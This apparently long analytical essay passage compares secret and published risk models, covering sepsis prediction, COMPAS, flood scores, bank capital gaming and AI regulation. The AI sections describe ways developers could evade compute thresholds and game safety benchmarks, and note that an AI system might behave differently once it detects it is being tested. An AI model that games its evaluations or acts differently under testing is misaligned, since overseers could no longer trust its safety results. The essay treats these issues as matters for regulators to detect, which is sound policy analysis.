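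In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered earlier reviews and counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. They then examined research on predicting which countries would fall into civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression for this, but several papers reported that complex models such as random forests did much better. Kapoor and Narayanan found that all of these papers failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than decades-old regressions.

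Some of the trouble came from filling in missing data. In an invented example, the growth rate is missing for many countries in many years, and a program fills the gaps in the training and test data together, using all the available information, including which years had wars. It finds that growth averaged −4% in war years and 3% in peaceful ones, and fills the gaps with those averages. The filled-in values now reveal which years had wars. A random forest can learn that a growth rate of exactly −4.0% means war, and it will be right on the test data as well. A logistic regression can only learn that lower growth makes war more likely, so it benefits much less from the mistake. Leakage thus tends to favour the complex model, and a regulator should be most suspicious when a vendor reports a large advantage over a simple one.

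According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. They had to examine the code in depth, which was possible because the original researchers had shared their code and data. These models were complex but not secret, so outsiders could find the exact fault. At Michigan, researchers without the developer's code could show that the sepsis model performed worse than advertised, but they had to infer why.

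Openness by itself did not prevent the mistakes. The papers passed peer review, and their conclusions stood until somebody reran the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that modellers fill in a "model info sheet", which requires them to argue, step by step, that no leakage has occurred. They think this would have exposed the leak in each of the civil war papers. A regulator could ask a vendor to fill in the same sheet, but without the code it would have to trust the answers.

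### A second version that passed

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version is still proprietary and is far more complex than the original. It is an ensemble of boosted decision trees with 66 inputs, which the developers selected from 900 candidates. Epic said its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86, but the only source outside researchers could cite for that range was a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

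This time, two studies supported the accuracy claim for the updated model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had lower AUCs at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94 in another hospital network, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. They also repeated Kamran's check. Under the definition used to train the model, removing scores that came after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference. Removing those that came after the first order for a lactate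 test, another sign that doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, still well above chance.

The simpler of Epic's two secret models failed its outside test, and the more complex one, version 2, passed. But version 2 was not easy to use, despite its good AUC. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching that share required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so the same score means different things in different hospitals, even though all four had tuned the model on their own patients.

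Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that measured accuracy also depends heavily on the scoring method. They tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays. The usual method, which uses only the highest score from each stay, gave an AUC of 0.86. But patients without sepsis typically went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while patients with sepsis typically stayed for nearly a week. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues found a much higher AUC of 0.84 for predictions over eight hours, using a version trained on local patients. It isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the training and how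 much to the details of the two studies' methods.

Epic sells other models on much the same terms. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's figures for those models with figures from outside researchers.

| What the model predicts | AUC according to Epic | AUC in outside studies |
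|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because their risks are similar. The third covered more than 200,000 older adults and found an AUC of 0.82, still clearly below Epic's figure. The claims for intensive care and ward deterioration were about right. All six models are secret and come from one company, so neither fact helps a buyer judge which figures to believe. A regulator can't correct for optimism by subtracting a standard amount, because the gap between claimed and independently measured AUC ranges from 0.01 to 0.15. An average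 can also hide large differences between hospitals. In one study, the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

A tool with a poor AUC may still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in which staff saw the sepsis alerts for some emergency patients but not for others. The patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial is good evidence for the whole arrangement, which included sending the alerts to a pharmacist, but it doesn't show that a simpler public score would have done worse. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model* reports that Epic's model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a common public score, while catching more sepsis. That figure comes from Epic's own analysis.

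Health care organisations can also be slow to stop using a model after a study finds problems with it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 were still using version 1, and 95 were using version 2.

### COMPAS against two inputs

COMPAS had a different problem. Its accuracy was roughly what its vendor said, but a far simpler rule did just as well.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS predicted recidivism correctly for about 65% of them, and a linear model that used only age and the number of prior convictions was correct for about 67%. People recruited online were right 62% of the time individually, and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers.

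The vendor, equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It first disputed Dressel and Farid's statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. It said that the risk assessment uses only six and that most of the others concern defendants' needs, such as treatment. Rudin, Wang and Coker count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the score for violent crime. These numbers may all be compatible, since a single input can summarise a dozen answers, but experts still had to argue about how many inputs a widely used model has.

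The second objection was that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their two-input rule on the same data, which would overstate its accuracy. They fitted it on 80% of the defendants and tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this many times. But equivant was right that this is not external validation. Every defendant came from one county, which gave the rule an advantage over a score developed elsewhere. This might well explain a lead of two percentage points, but it is unlikely to hide a large gap in COMPAS's favour.

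The vendor also welcomed the result as confirmation that COMPAS meets the usual standard for such tools, an AUC of about 0.70. Other researchers sided with the vendor in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, claiming in the title that the algorithm outperforms individual humans and matches a group of 20. Both readings fit the figures. They support the accuracy claim but give no reason to pay for a secret formula, because the formula added no measurable benefit.

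Angelino and colleagues had already pushed simplicity further in 2017 with CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It works by proving that whole families of lists can't beat the best one found so far, which lets it skip them and still guarantee that no better list exists for the training data, given a penalty on length. As Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) explains, the data is public and the code is free. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, print one of its products. It predicts an arrest if the defendant

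- is a man aged 19 or 20,
- is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, lists like this were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can also see its faults. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, just as it does for someone with ten offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with a clean record. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using the list. Their point is that people can criticise its faults because they are visible.

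### The errors that secrecy hid

With COMPAS, outsiders had to guess at such faults, and at least one prominent guess seems to have been wrong. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Its reporters had to assume how the score depends on age, and Rudin and colleagues argue that they assumed the wrong form. If the adjustment for age is wrong and defendants of one race are younger than those of another, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction suggests that the score need not depend on race except through age and criminal history, but they can't confirm that either.

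Northpointe answered that the equation in its guide for practitioners was an informal description and that technical details were beyond the guide's scope. In saying so, Northpointe more or less conceded that the software doesn't use the printed formula. ProPublica had published its data and code, so others could find the flaw in its analysis, but nobody could check COMPAS in the same way.

Secrecy also hides mistakes about individuals. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores. An outsider can't tell whether the cause is a typing error, a fault in the calculation or the model working as intended. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, describes a Mr Rodríguez, who was denied parole in New York after an error in his COMPAS assessment. He could identify the wrong answer on his questionnaire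 but couldn't find out how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. Transparent scores suffer from bad data too, and Rudin and colleagues mention one such error that led to the release of a man who then committed murder. But when a score is transparent, someone with the formula and the person's file can find the mistake.

Northpointe also replied that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring. That is a serious answer to the charge that courts are buying a tool they can't inspect, but it doesn't help defendants, who were told in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, that the weights were proprietary. Northpointe also accused its critics of confusing secrecy with complexity. This is a fair point, but an awkward one for Northpointe, because by the company's own account COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs,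 so complexity can't excuse the lack of disclosure. Northpointe has since said that it is trying to make the model public under a patent.

### Climate scores for individual homes

Hospitals learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, and courts learn within a few years whether a defendant was arrested again. An estimate that a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year is much harder to check, and several companies now sell such estimates.

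First Street, the best known, estimates flood, fire and other risks for nearly every home in the United States. In 2020 it counted 14.6 million properties at substantial risk of flooding, while the federal government's maps showed 8.7 million. Much of the difference arises because the federal maps largely ignore floods caused by heavy rain. But models disagree about individual homes too. In 2024 Schubert, Mach and Sanders compared First Street's data for Los Angeles with their own model, which represents the city's drains in detail. The two had only about a one-in-four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk, and their estimates of the people and property exposed in individual municipalities differed by a factor of 4 to 18. CarbonPlan, a nonprofit, gave the same addresses to two commercial vendors, Jupiter Intelligence and XDI, and found that their scores often conflicted.

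Such comparisons show that at least one model is wrong about a given house, but they can't show which. Schubert and colleagues had built one of the two models they compared, and no recent flood in Los Angeles was big enough to settle the question.

Zillow, the largest American property website, added First Street's scores to its listings in 2024 and removed them in November 2025, leaving only a link to First Street's own site. The New York Times reported that Zillow acted after complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies it with listings. The service's chief executive, Art Carter, said that whole neighbourhoods were given a 50% chance of flooding within the year, though they hadn't flooded for 40 or 50 years. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence against the scores, because a house with a 50% chance each year would stay dry for ten years only about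 once in a thousand times. Even if the risk used to be half as high, it would stay dry for 40 years only about once in 100,000. But Carter published no list of the homes. As with sepsis, the answer also depends on what counts as a case, since a few centimetres of water against an outside wall may count as a flood in a model but never be recorded.

Estate agents also had a motive to complain, since bad scores can put off buyers. Zillow's decision is therefore better evidence of commercial pressure than of inaccuracy. Homeowners had the fairer complaint that they had no good way to challenge a score that might lower the value of their house.

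First Street defended its models as peer-reviewed and tested against real events, and argued that hiding the scores leaves buyers to discover the risk after they have paid. Its main evidence came from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. It said it had rated more than 90% of the homes that burned as being at severe or extreme risk, and had done better than the state's official maps. The fires were a real test, but the 90% figure covers only the homes that burned. A map that rated every home in the county as extreme would have scored 100%. To judge the claim, a buyer would also need to know how many homes with the same ratings did not burn. Success with fire is also weak evidence for the accuracy of the flood scores that Carter was complaining about.

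Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. First Street publishes long descriptions of its methods but keeps much of the software private, and the models are complex simulations that no homeowner could rerun. Full access to the code would let specialists look for mistakes, as state reviewers do with the hurricane and wildfire models that insurers use, but there would still be too few floods to test the predictions against. Pooling many homes only partly solves this, because neighbouring homes tend to flood together. Among 10,000 homes at 1% annual risk, about 100 should flood in an average year, but one storm can flood hundreds of them and several years may then pass with none. A vendor's figures could be far too high or too low for a long time before anyone could tell from the flood record.

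## Which kind of model is easier to game?

A developer that wants to release an AI system benefits from a low risk rating even if the rating is wrong, whereas a hospital gains nothing from a sepsis model that misses sepsis. A developer that runs its own opaque model can adjust the model until it gives a low rating, and one that faces a published rule can adjust the inputs instead. The best evidence on adjusting models comes from banks, and some of the best on adjusting inputs comes from an experiment with phone users in Kenya.

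### How banks came to set their own capital requirements

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and taxpayers do. Banks generally want less of it than regulators do. The minimum comes from the Basel accords, which supervisors from many countries negotiate.

Basel I, agreed in 1988, sorted assets into a few categories, gave each a fixed risk weight, and required capital worth 8% of the weighted total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan needed €8 of capital. Anyone could check the calculation, but banks could also exploit the fixed weights. A loan to a shaky company needed the same capital as a loan to a solid one but paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the riskier loan.

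Basel II, which reached Germany in 2007, let banks choose between two ways of setting risk weights. The standard approach kept a fixed weight for most company loans. Under the other approach, the bank's own models estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a Basel formula turned that probability into a risk weight. A default probability of 0.38% led to a weight of 65%, which required about €5.20 of capital per €100 lent. A probability of 0.54% led to a weight of 76% and required about €6.10.

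Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and every reduction in an estimate saved them capital.

### What German banks predicted and what happened

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults. It used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted internal models, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans.

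Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its internal models and others under the standard approach. It estimated default probabilities for both, but the estimates affected its capital only for the loans under internal models.

| | Internal models | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
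| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% and 3.0% | 1.9% and 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The predictions for loans under internal models were too low in every year. Those for loans under the standard approach were about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that. The recession can't explain this difference, since it affected both groups.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same company from two banks in the same year, when only one bank had moved its loan to internal models. Estimates of the same company's risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. The banks also charged more interest on loans under internal models, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

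The errors were largest among the loans that looked safest, where a slightly lower estimate saves the most capital under the Basel formula. In the quarter of loans that looked safest, the banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. They needed €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 if the formula had used actual default rates. By a rough calculation, the same correction for all loans under internal models would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

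The internal models ranked borrowers well, slightly better than the models for the other loans did, but they were poorly calibrated. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have been satisfied.

The banks need not have committed fraud to underestimate defaults. Their estimates for existing loans did not fall when the loans moved to internal models. The problem was mostly in new lending. In 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped considering unfavourable impressions that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers. If so, the banks gamed their models partly by leaving out judgements that were never recorded.

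The study is strong evidence that estimates get worse when money depends on them, but it doesn't show that the standard approach is safe from gaming. The banks had no reason to distort their estimates for loans under that approach, but the fixed weight still gave them a reason to lend to riskier companies.

### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

American supervisors collect risk estimates from large banks that share a loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these confidential data to compare 15 banks' estimates for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. A borrower's probability of default should not depend on which bank estimates it. But some banks consistently gave lower estimates than others, and they tended to be the ones with the least capital. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by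 a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos doubt that banks with little capital were just more optimistic, because the pattern also held within individual banks as their capital rose and fell. The low estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates those banks charged, so the estimates seem to have left out information that the banks had. But the study compares the banks' estimates with one another and not with later defaults, so it can't show which bank was right, and all 15 banks' estimates may have been too low.

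The two studies differ on one point. The German banks underestimated risk most for the safest borrowers, while the bias of American banks with little capital was greater for riskier ones. Each team attributes its result to the shape of the Basel formula. Since that shape can apparently explain opposite patterns, it is weaker evidence of deliberate gaming than either team suggests.

### The output floor

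The final Basel III standards, published in 2017, allow internal models but limit how much a bank can gain from them. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard approach.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain by gaming its models, but doesn't eliminate the gain. Suppose the standard approach gives a bank a total of €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion. At 8%, the standard approach would require €8 billion of capital and the models €4.8 billion. The floor raises the models' total to €72.5 billion and the requirement to €5.8 billion. Lowering the estimate further, to €50 billion, would save the bank nothing. But a bank with the same standard total and an honest estimate of €90 billion could lower its estimate to €72.5 billion and cut its requirement by €1.4 billion.

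The EU has applied most of Basel III since January 2025 and is phasing in the floor. A&O Shearman's *Prudential regulation in 2026* puts the end of the transition in 2030, and KPMG's *Basel 3.1* puts it in 2032, apparently because some temporary reliefs outlast the main schedule. Banks want a weaker floor, and a European Commission consultation reopened the question in 2026. CEPS's *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026) argues against weakening the floor because banks' risk-weighted totals still differ for reasons unrelated to their loans.

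The UK published its final rules in January 2026, as Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports. The rules take effect in January 2027, and the floor should reach its full level in 2030. US regulators went further in March 2026 and proposed abolishing most use of internal models for credit risk.

### When people know the rule

A published rule has a different weakness, because people who know how it will classify them change their behaviour to get a better result. The rule then stops working as it did on the data used to build it. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification.

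Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe this with a short formula. Suppose a rule pays *b* for each unit of some behaviour, and it costs a person ½*cx*² to do *x* units more than usual. The person's gain is *bx* − ½*cx*², which is largest when

*x* = *b* / *c*

People therefore change a behaviour more when the rule rewards it more and when it is easier to change. Björkegren and colleagues measured *c* for dozens of phone habits in Kenya and found it was about 0.035 US cents for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of half a cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 14 extra texts a week but make only one extra call.

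Gaming does harm because some people can do it more easily than others. If everyone sent 14 extra texts, the rule-maker could subtract 14 from each total and lose nothing. But in Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A high score could therefore mean that someone has the quality the rule is meant to detect, or just that they are good at gaming.

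### The Kenyan experiment

Many Kenyan lenders use phone data to decide who gets a small loan. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these lenders and gave it to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. In the final stage, the app offered people rewards, for example up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Some people saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how different behaviour would change their payment.

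The researchers compared two kinds of formula, each with at most three inputs. The standard kind used the inputs that best predicted the answer when people had no reason to pretend. The robust kind also accounted for how easily people could change each input. To predict income, the robust formula gave outgoing texts almost three quarters less weight than the standard one did, dropped incoming texts, and relied mainly on outgoing calls.

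The table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, across all the qualities that the app tried to guess.

| Formula | No reward for gaming | Reward, formula secret | Reward, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard formula's error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one increased error by 9.3%, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 18%. The robust formula was slightly more accurate when both were secret, so disclosing it would increase error by about 11% for a rule-maker already using it in secret.

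These results are encouraging for published rules, but phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas could easily be due to chance. All the formulas were simple, so the experiment measured the loss from disclosing a formula but not the loss from using a simple one.

Secrecy protected the formulas in the experiment, since people who hadn't seen them often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But those people had only a week, and only a few dollars were at stake. Björkegren and colleagues also mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a real lender's secret algorithm for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

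### Gaps in compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a published rule that uses a single input, training computation, as a rough proxy for what an AI system can do. A developer can game it by getting the same capability from less computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to do this.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" system on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, never release it, and sell a student that took 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold. They propose that the law should cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold. This would close the legal gap, but regulators could enforce the rule only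 if they knew that the teacher existed.

A developer could train a system to just below the threshold and later fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected data. The revoked US order did not say whether fine-tuning would count toward the threshold. The EU AI Act does count it, so this gap is smaller in Europe. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original computation, because they calculate that smaller amounts seldom detectably improve general ability. They acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 1% or less.

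A developer can also increase inference computation, the computation a system uses to answer each request. A system that makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons about it for longer, can match one that had much more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training. A system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. They doubt that many developers would do this just to avoid the law, because every answer would cost more. The extra cost would matter less to a criminal user with one valuable target, who may need only a few good answers.

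Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use all of these techniques, so using them is not proof of gaming. For example, a cheap student system is an attractive product even where no threshold exists.

### Training towards the test

Developers can game benchmarks more directly, by training their systems on the test questions. This can also happen by accident when questions posted online end up in the training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8K, a public benchmark. Some systems scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best systems of the time showed little sign of this.

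A developer can also choose what to submit. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the public version ranked far lower. Shivalika Singh and colleagues later found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would typically have made the highest score about two standard errors too high.

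In these cases, developers wanted high scores. Before a release decision, a developer would want a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, or a high score on a test of whether the system refuses dangerous requests. The developer could train the system to refuse the exact questions in a public test without removing the underlying knowledge.

Training towards a test is not always gaming, though. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, that an exam can lead students to learn the subject. Likewise, a checklist that gives credit for strong protection against theft is working as intended if a developer improves its security to earn the credit.

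### Making a rule harder to game

One remedy is to rely on inputs that are hard to fake. A report that an outside team tried for a month to break a developer's safeguards and failed is much harder to fake than the developer's own description of them, which is easy to embellish. But a regulator shouldn't automatically discard every input that developers can influence. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, discarding all manipulable inputs sometimes lost so much information that predictions got worse, and giving those inputs less weight worked better.

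In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers what evidence could replace a developer's own report of the compute it used. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a developer can split its training between several cloud companies. Chips that count their own operations would provide better evidence, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

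Hidden test questions are a good defence against memorisation. Suppose a system refuses 98% of 200 dangerous requests in a public test but only 80% of 200 similar requests its developer has never seen. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the developer has probably trained towards the public test. But the questions are hard to keep hidden. If the system runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record each question, so examiners need a steady supply of new ones. Even new questions won't help if the system can tell it is being tested and behaves differently.

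Revising a formula frequently can fail to stop gaming. In one simulation, Björkegren and colleagues refitted a formula each time people had adapted to it. Every new version fitted the latest data well, then failed when people adapted again. The error went from about 4,200 to 1,500 and back to 4,200, and was still swinging after 1,000 revisions. A robust formula had an error of 7. They chose the simulation's numbers to show how badly revision can go. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four revisions brought the standard formula close to the robust one, but further revisions made it worse.

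Regulators also revise rules slowly. German banks began using internal models to set capital requirements in 2007, the 2017 standards introduced the output floor, and the floor will not reach its full level in Europe before 2030.

### Which form of gaming can outsiders detect?

A firm's own model is probably easier to game than a published rule, because lowering an estimate takes almost no effort, while changing a real input usually takes some. A lowered estimate is also harder for outsiders to catch.

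Gaming a published rule often leaves traces. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided which households qualified for social programmes. The officials then manipulated households' scores, and the amount involved was equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover uncovered this when they saw that far more households than before had scores just below the cut-off. Outsiders can look for similar clusters around any published cut-off, if there are enough cases. They can check a benchmark result by writing new questions or by comparing the system that a developer tested with the one it released. Llama 4's ranking came under suspicion within days, because anyone could try the released version.

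Behn and colleagues needed the central bank's loan register and several years of defaults to find the German banks' errors, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The American method is more promising for AI because it can be used before any harm occurs. A regulator could ask several assessors to rate the same system. If the developer's own rating were regularly the lowest, that would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove the developer wrong.

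Public information about a company may also discourage gaming. In the German data, the underestimates were smaller for the few companies that had public credit ratings. In the American data, the bias appeared mainly in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

But publishing a rule doesn't help outsiders detect gaming if they can't measure the rule's inputs. Compute thresholds are public, yet Ansari finds that governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent way to detect undisclosed training runs or distillation. A developer that hides the teacher system it distilled from is about as hard to catch as a bank that skews its estimates. At present, outsiders can reliably detect gaming only when they can run the system or measure the input themselves.

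## Can a model be audited without being published?

People who can't run a system or measure its inputs may still be able to rely on someone who can. Accountants examine a company's books without publishing them, and an inspector could examine a secret risk model the same way. American states do this with insurers' models, and AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their risk reports. Several arrangements fall between full publication and secrecy, and each leaves a different gap.

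| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the public learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | everything | everything | rivals copy the model or people game it |
| Confidential state review | code, data and staff | the standards, part of the vendor's evidence, the verdict | the standards miss an error |
| Review of a private report | what the developer wrote, plus answers to questions | the reviewer's opinion and reasons | the developer left something out |
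| Embedded evaluators | internal tools, data and staff | a report, minus redactions | the developer removes evidence or ends the access |
| Cryptographic proof | the proof and the result | which model gave the result | the model is wrong |
| After-the-fact explanation | a simplified account of the model | the same account, or none | the account doesn't match the model |

### How Florida audits hurricane models

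Insurers estimate hurricane losses by simulating thousands of storms and calculating the damage each would do to insured homes. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew made several insurers insolvent, Florida's legislature set up a commission of experts to judge these models. The law makes it state policy to encourage "the most sophisticated actuarial methods" for setting premiums.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains the current rules, 38 standards on subjects from meteorology to software security. One requires a model to reproduce the losses from known hurricanes. Others require logical relationships between risk and loss. For example, the insurer's estimated loss shouldn't rise when a building gets stronger or when the homeowner agrees to pay more of each claim. A regulator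 could test a secret AI risk model in much the same way, by checking that the rating never improves when someone removes a safeguard.

A vendor files a written submission, and a team of specialists then audits the model on site. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's Report To Speaker Rubio* describes the team as a meteorologist, a structural engineer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist. The Commission discusses trade secrets in closed sessions and the rest in public. Since 2010 it has had to record the closed sessions in full, but the recordings are also secret.

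In an analysis of the law, Florida Senate staff explained that model details are kept secret because others could copy a fully published model, which would then lose all its value to the vendor. The exemption therefore lets vendors show the Commission everything. The public still sees a good deal, including estimated losses for each ZIP code and some comparisons with past losses. But it can't see one important test, the comparison with claims from Citizens, the state-backed insurer, because the Commission treats that test as a trade secret.

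Insurers must use an accepted model as it stands when they apply to change their premiums. They therefore can't adjust its estimates in their own favour, as German banks did, though they may be able to choose among several accepted models. Even when a model has been accepted, the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) leave the decision on premiums to the state's Office of Insurance Regulation.

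The Office also checks the results in insurers' applications against those of a public hurricane model, which it funds and which a team led by Florida International University built. State law requires insurers to supply loss data for the model. The public model is no simpler than the private ones, and a difference between their results doesn't show which is wrong, but it gives officials a specific question to ask the vendor. They would otherwise have to find that question by reading the vendor's code.

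Florida's caution has made a difference at least once. In 2006 the vendor Risk Management Solutions raised its estimates of hurricane losses in Florida and nearby states by about 40%, after asking a small panel of scientists how many storms to expect over the next five years. For premiums, Florida kept to models based on the long-term hurricane record. No hurricane then hit the state until 2016. That could be luck, but the higher estimates relied on a short-term forecast with no track record. The audit covered only part of the market, though. Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, could still use the higher estimates, and homeowners eventually pay for reinsurance through their premiums.

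Expert review also depends on keeping the expert seats filled. In November 2025, five of the Commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for a meteorologist, a statistician and a computer systems expert. Its on-site team had specialists in all three fields, but none of the sitting members, who vote on the team's findings, had those specialties.

### California's wildfire models

California kept a simple rule much longer. Until 2025, home insurers had to base the catastrophe part of their premiums on average losses over at least 20 years. Anyone with the figures could check that average, but it responds slowly when the risk changes. If losses run at $1 million a year for 15 years and then at $4 million for five, the 20-year average is $1.75 million, less than half the current level. After a series of destructive fires, insurers complained that they couldn't charge enough, and several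 stopped selling new policies.

Since January 2025, California has let insurers use wildfire simulations if they commit to selling more policies in high-risk areas. The Department of Insurance reviews the models itself, whereas Florida uses a separate commission. The department finished its first reviews, of models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, within the year. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected to secret models because a 1988 ballot measure entitles the public to see the information behind a premium. The department responded with a confidential review that outside parties can join if they agree to protect the trade secrets.

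California also plans a public wildfire model. A group led by Cal Poly Humboldt, a state university, worked on the design, and SB 429, a law passed in 2025, set up a programme to develop it. Until it is ready, the department can compare the commercial models only with one another and with past fires. The department therefore approved complex models before it had the kind of independent comparison Florida's officials have used for years.

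### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No public body reviews AI risk models in this way. The nearest equivalent is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its system Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was close to zero.

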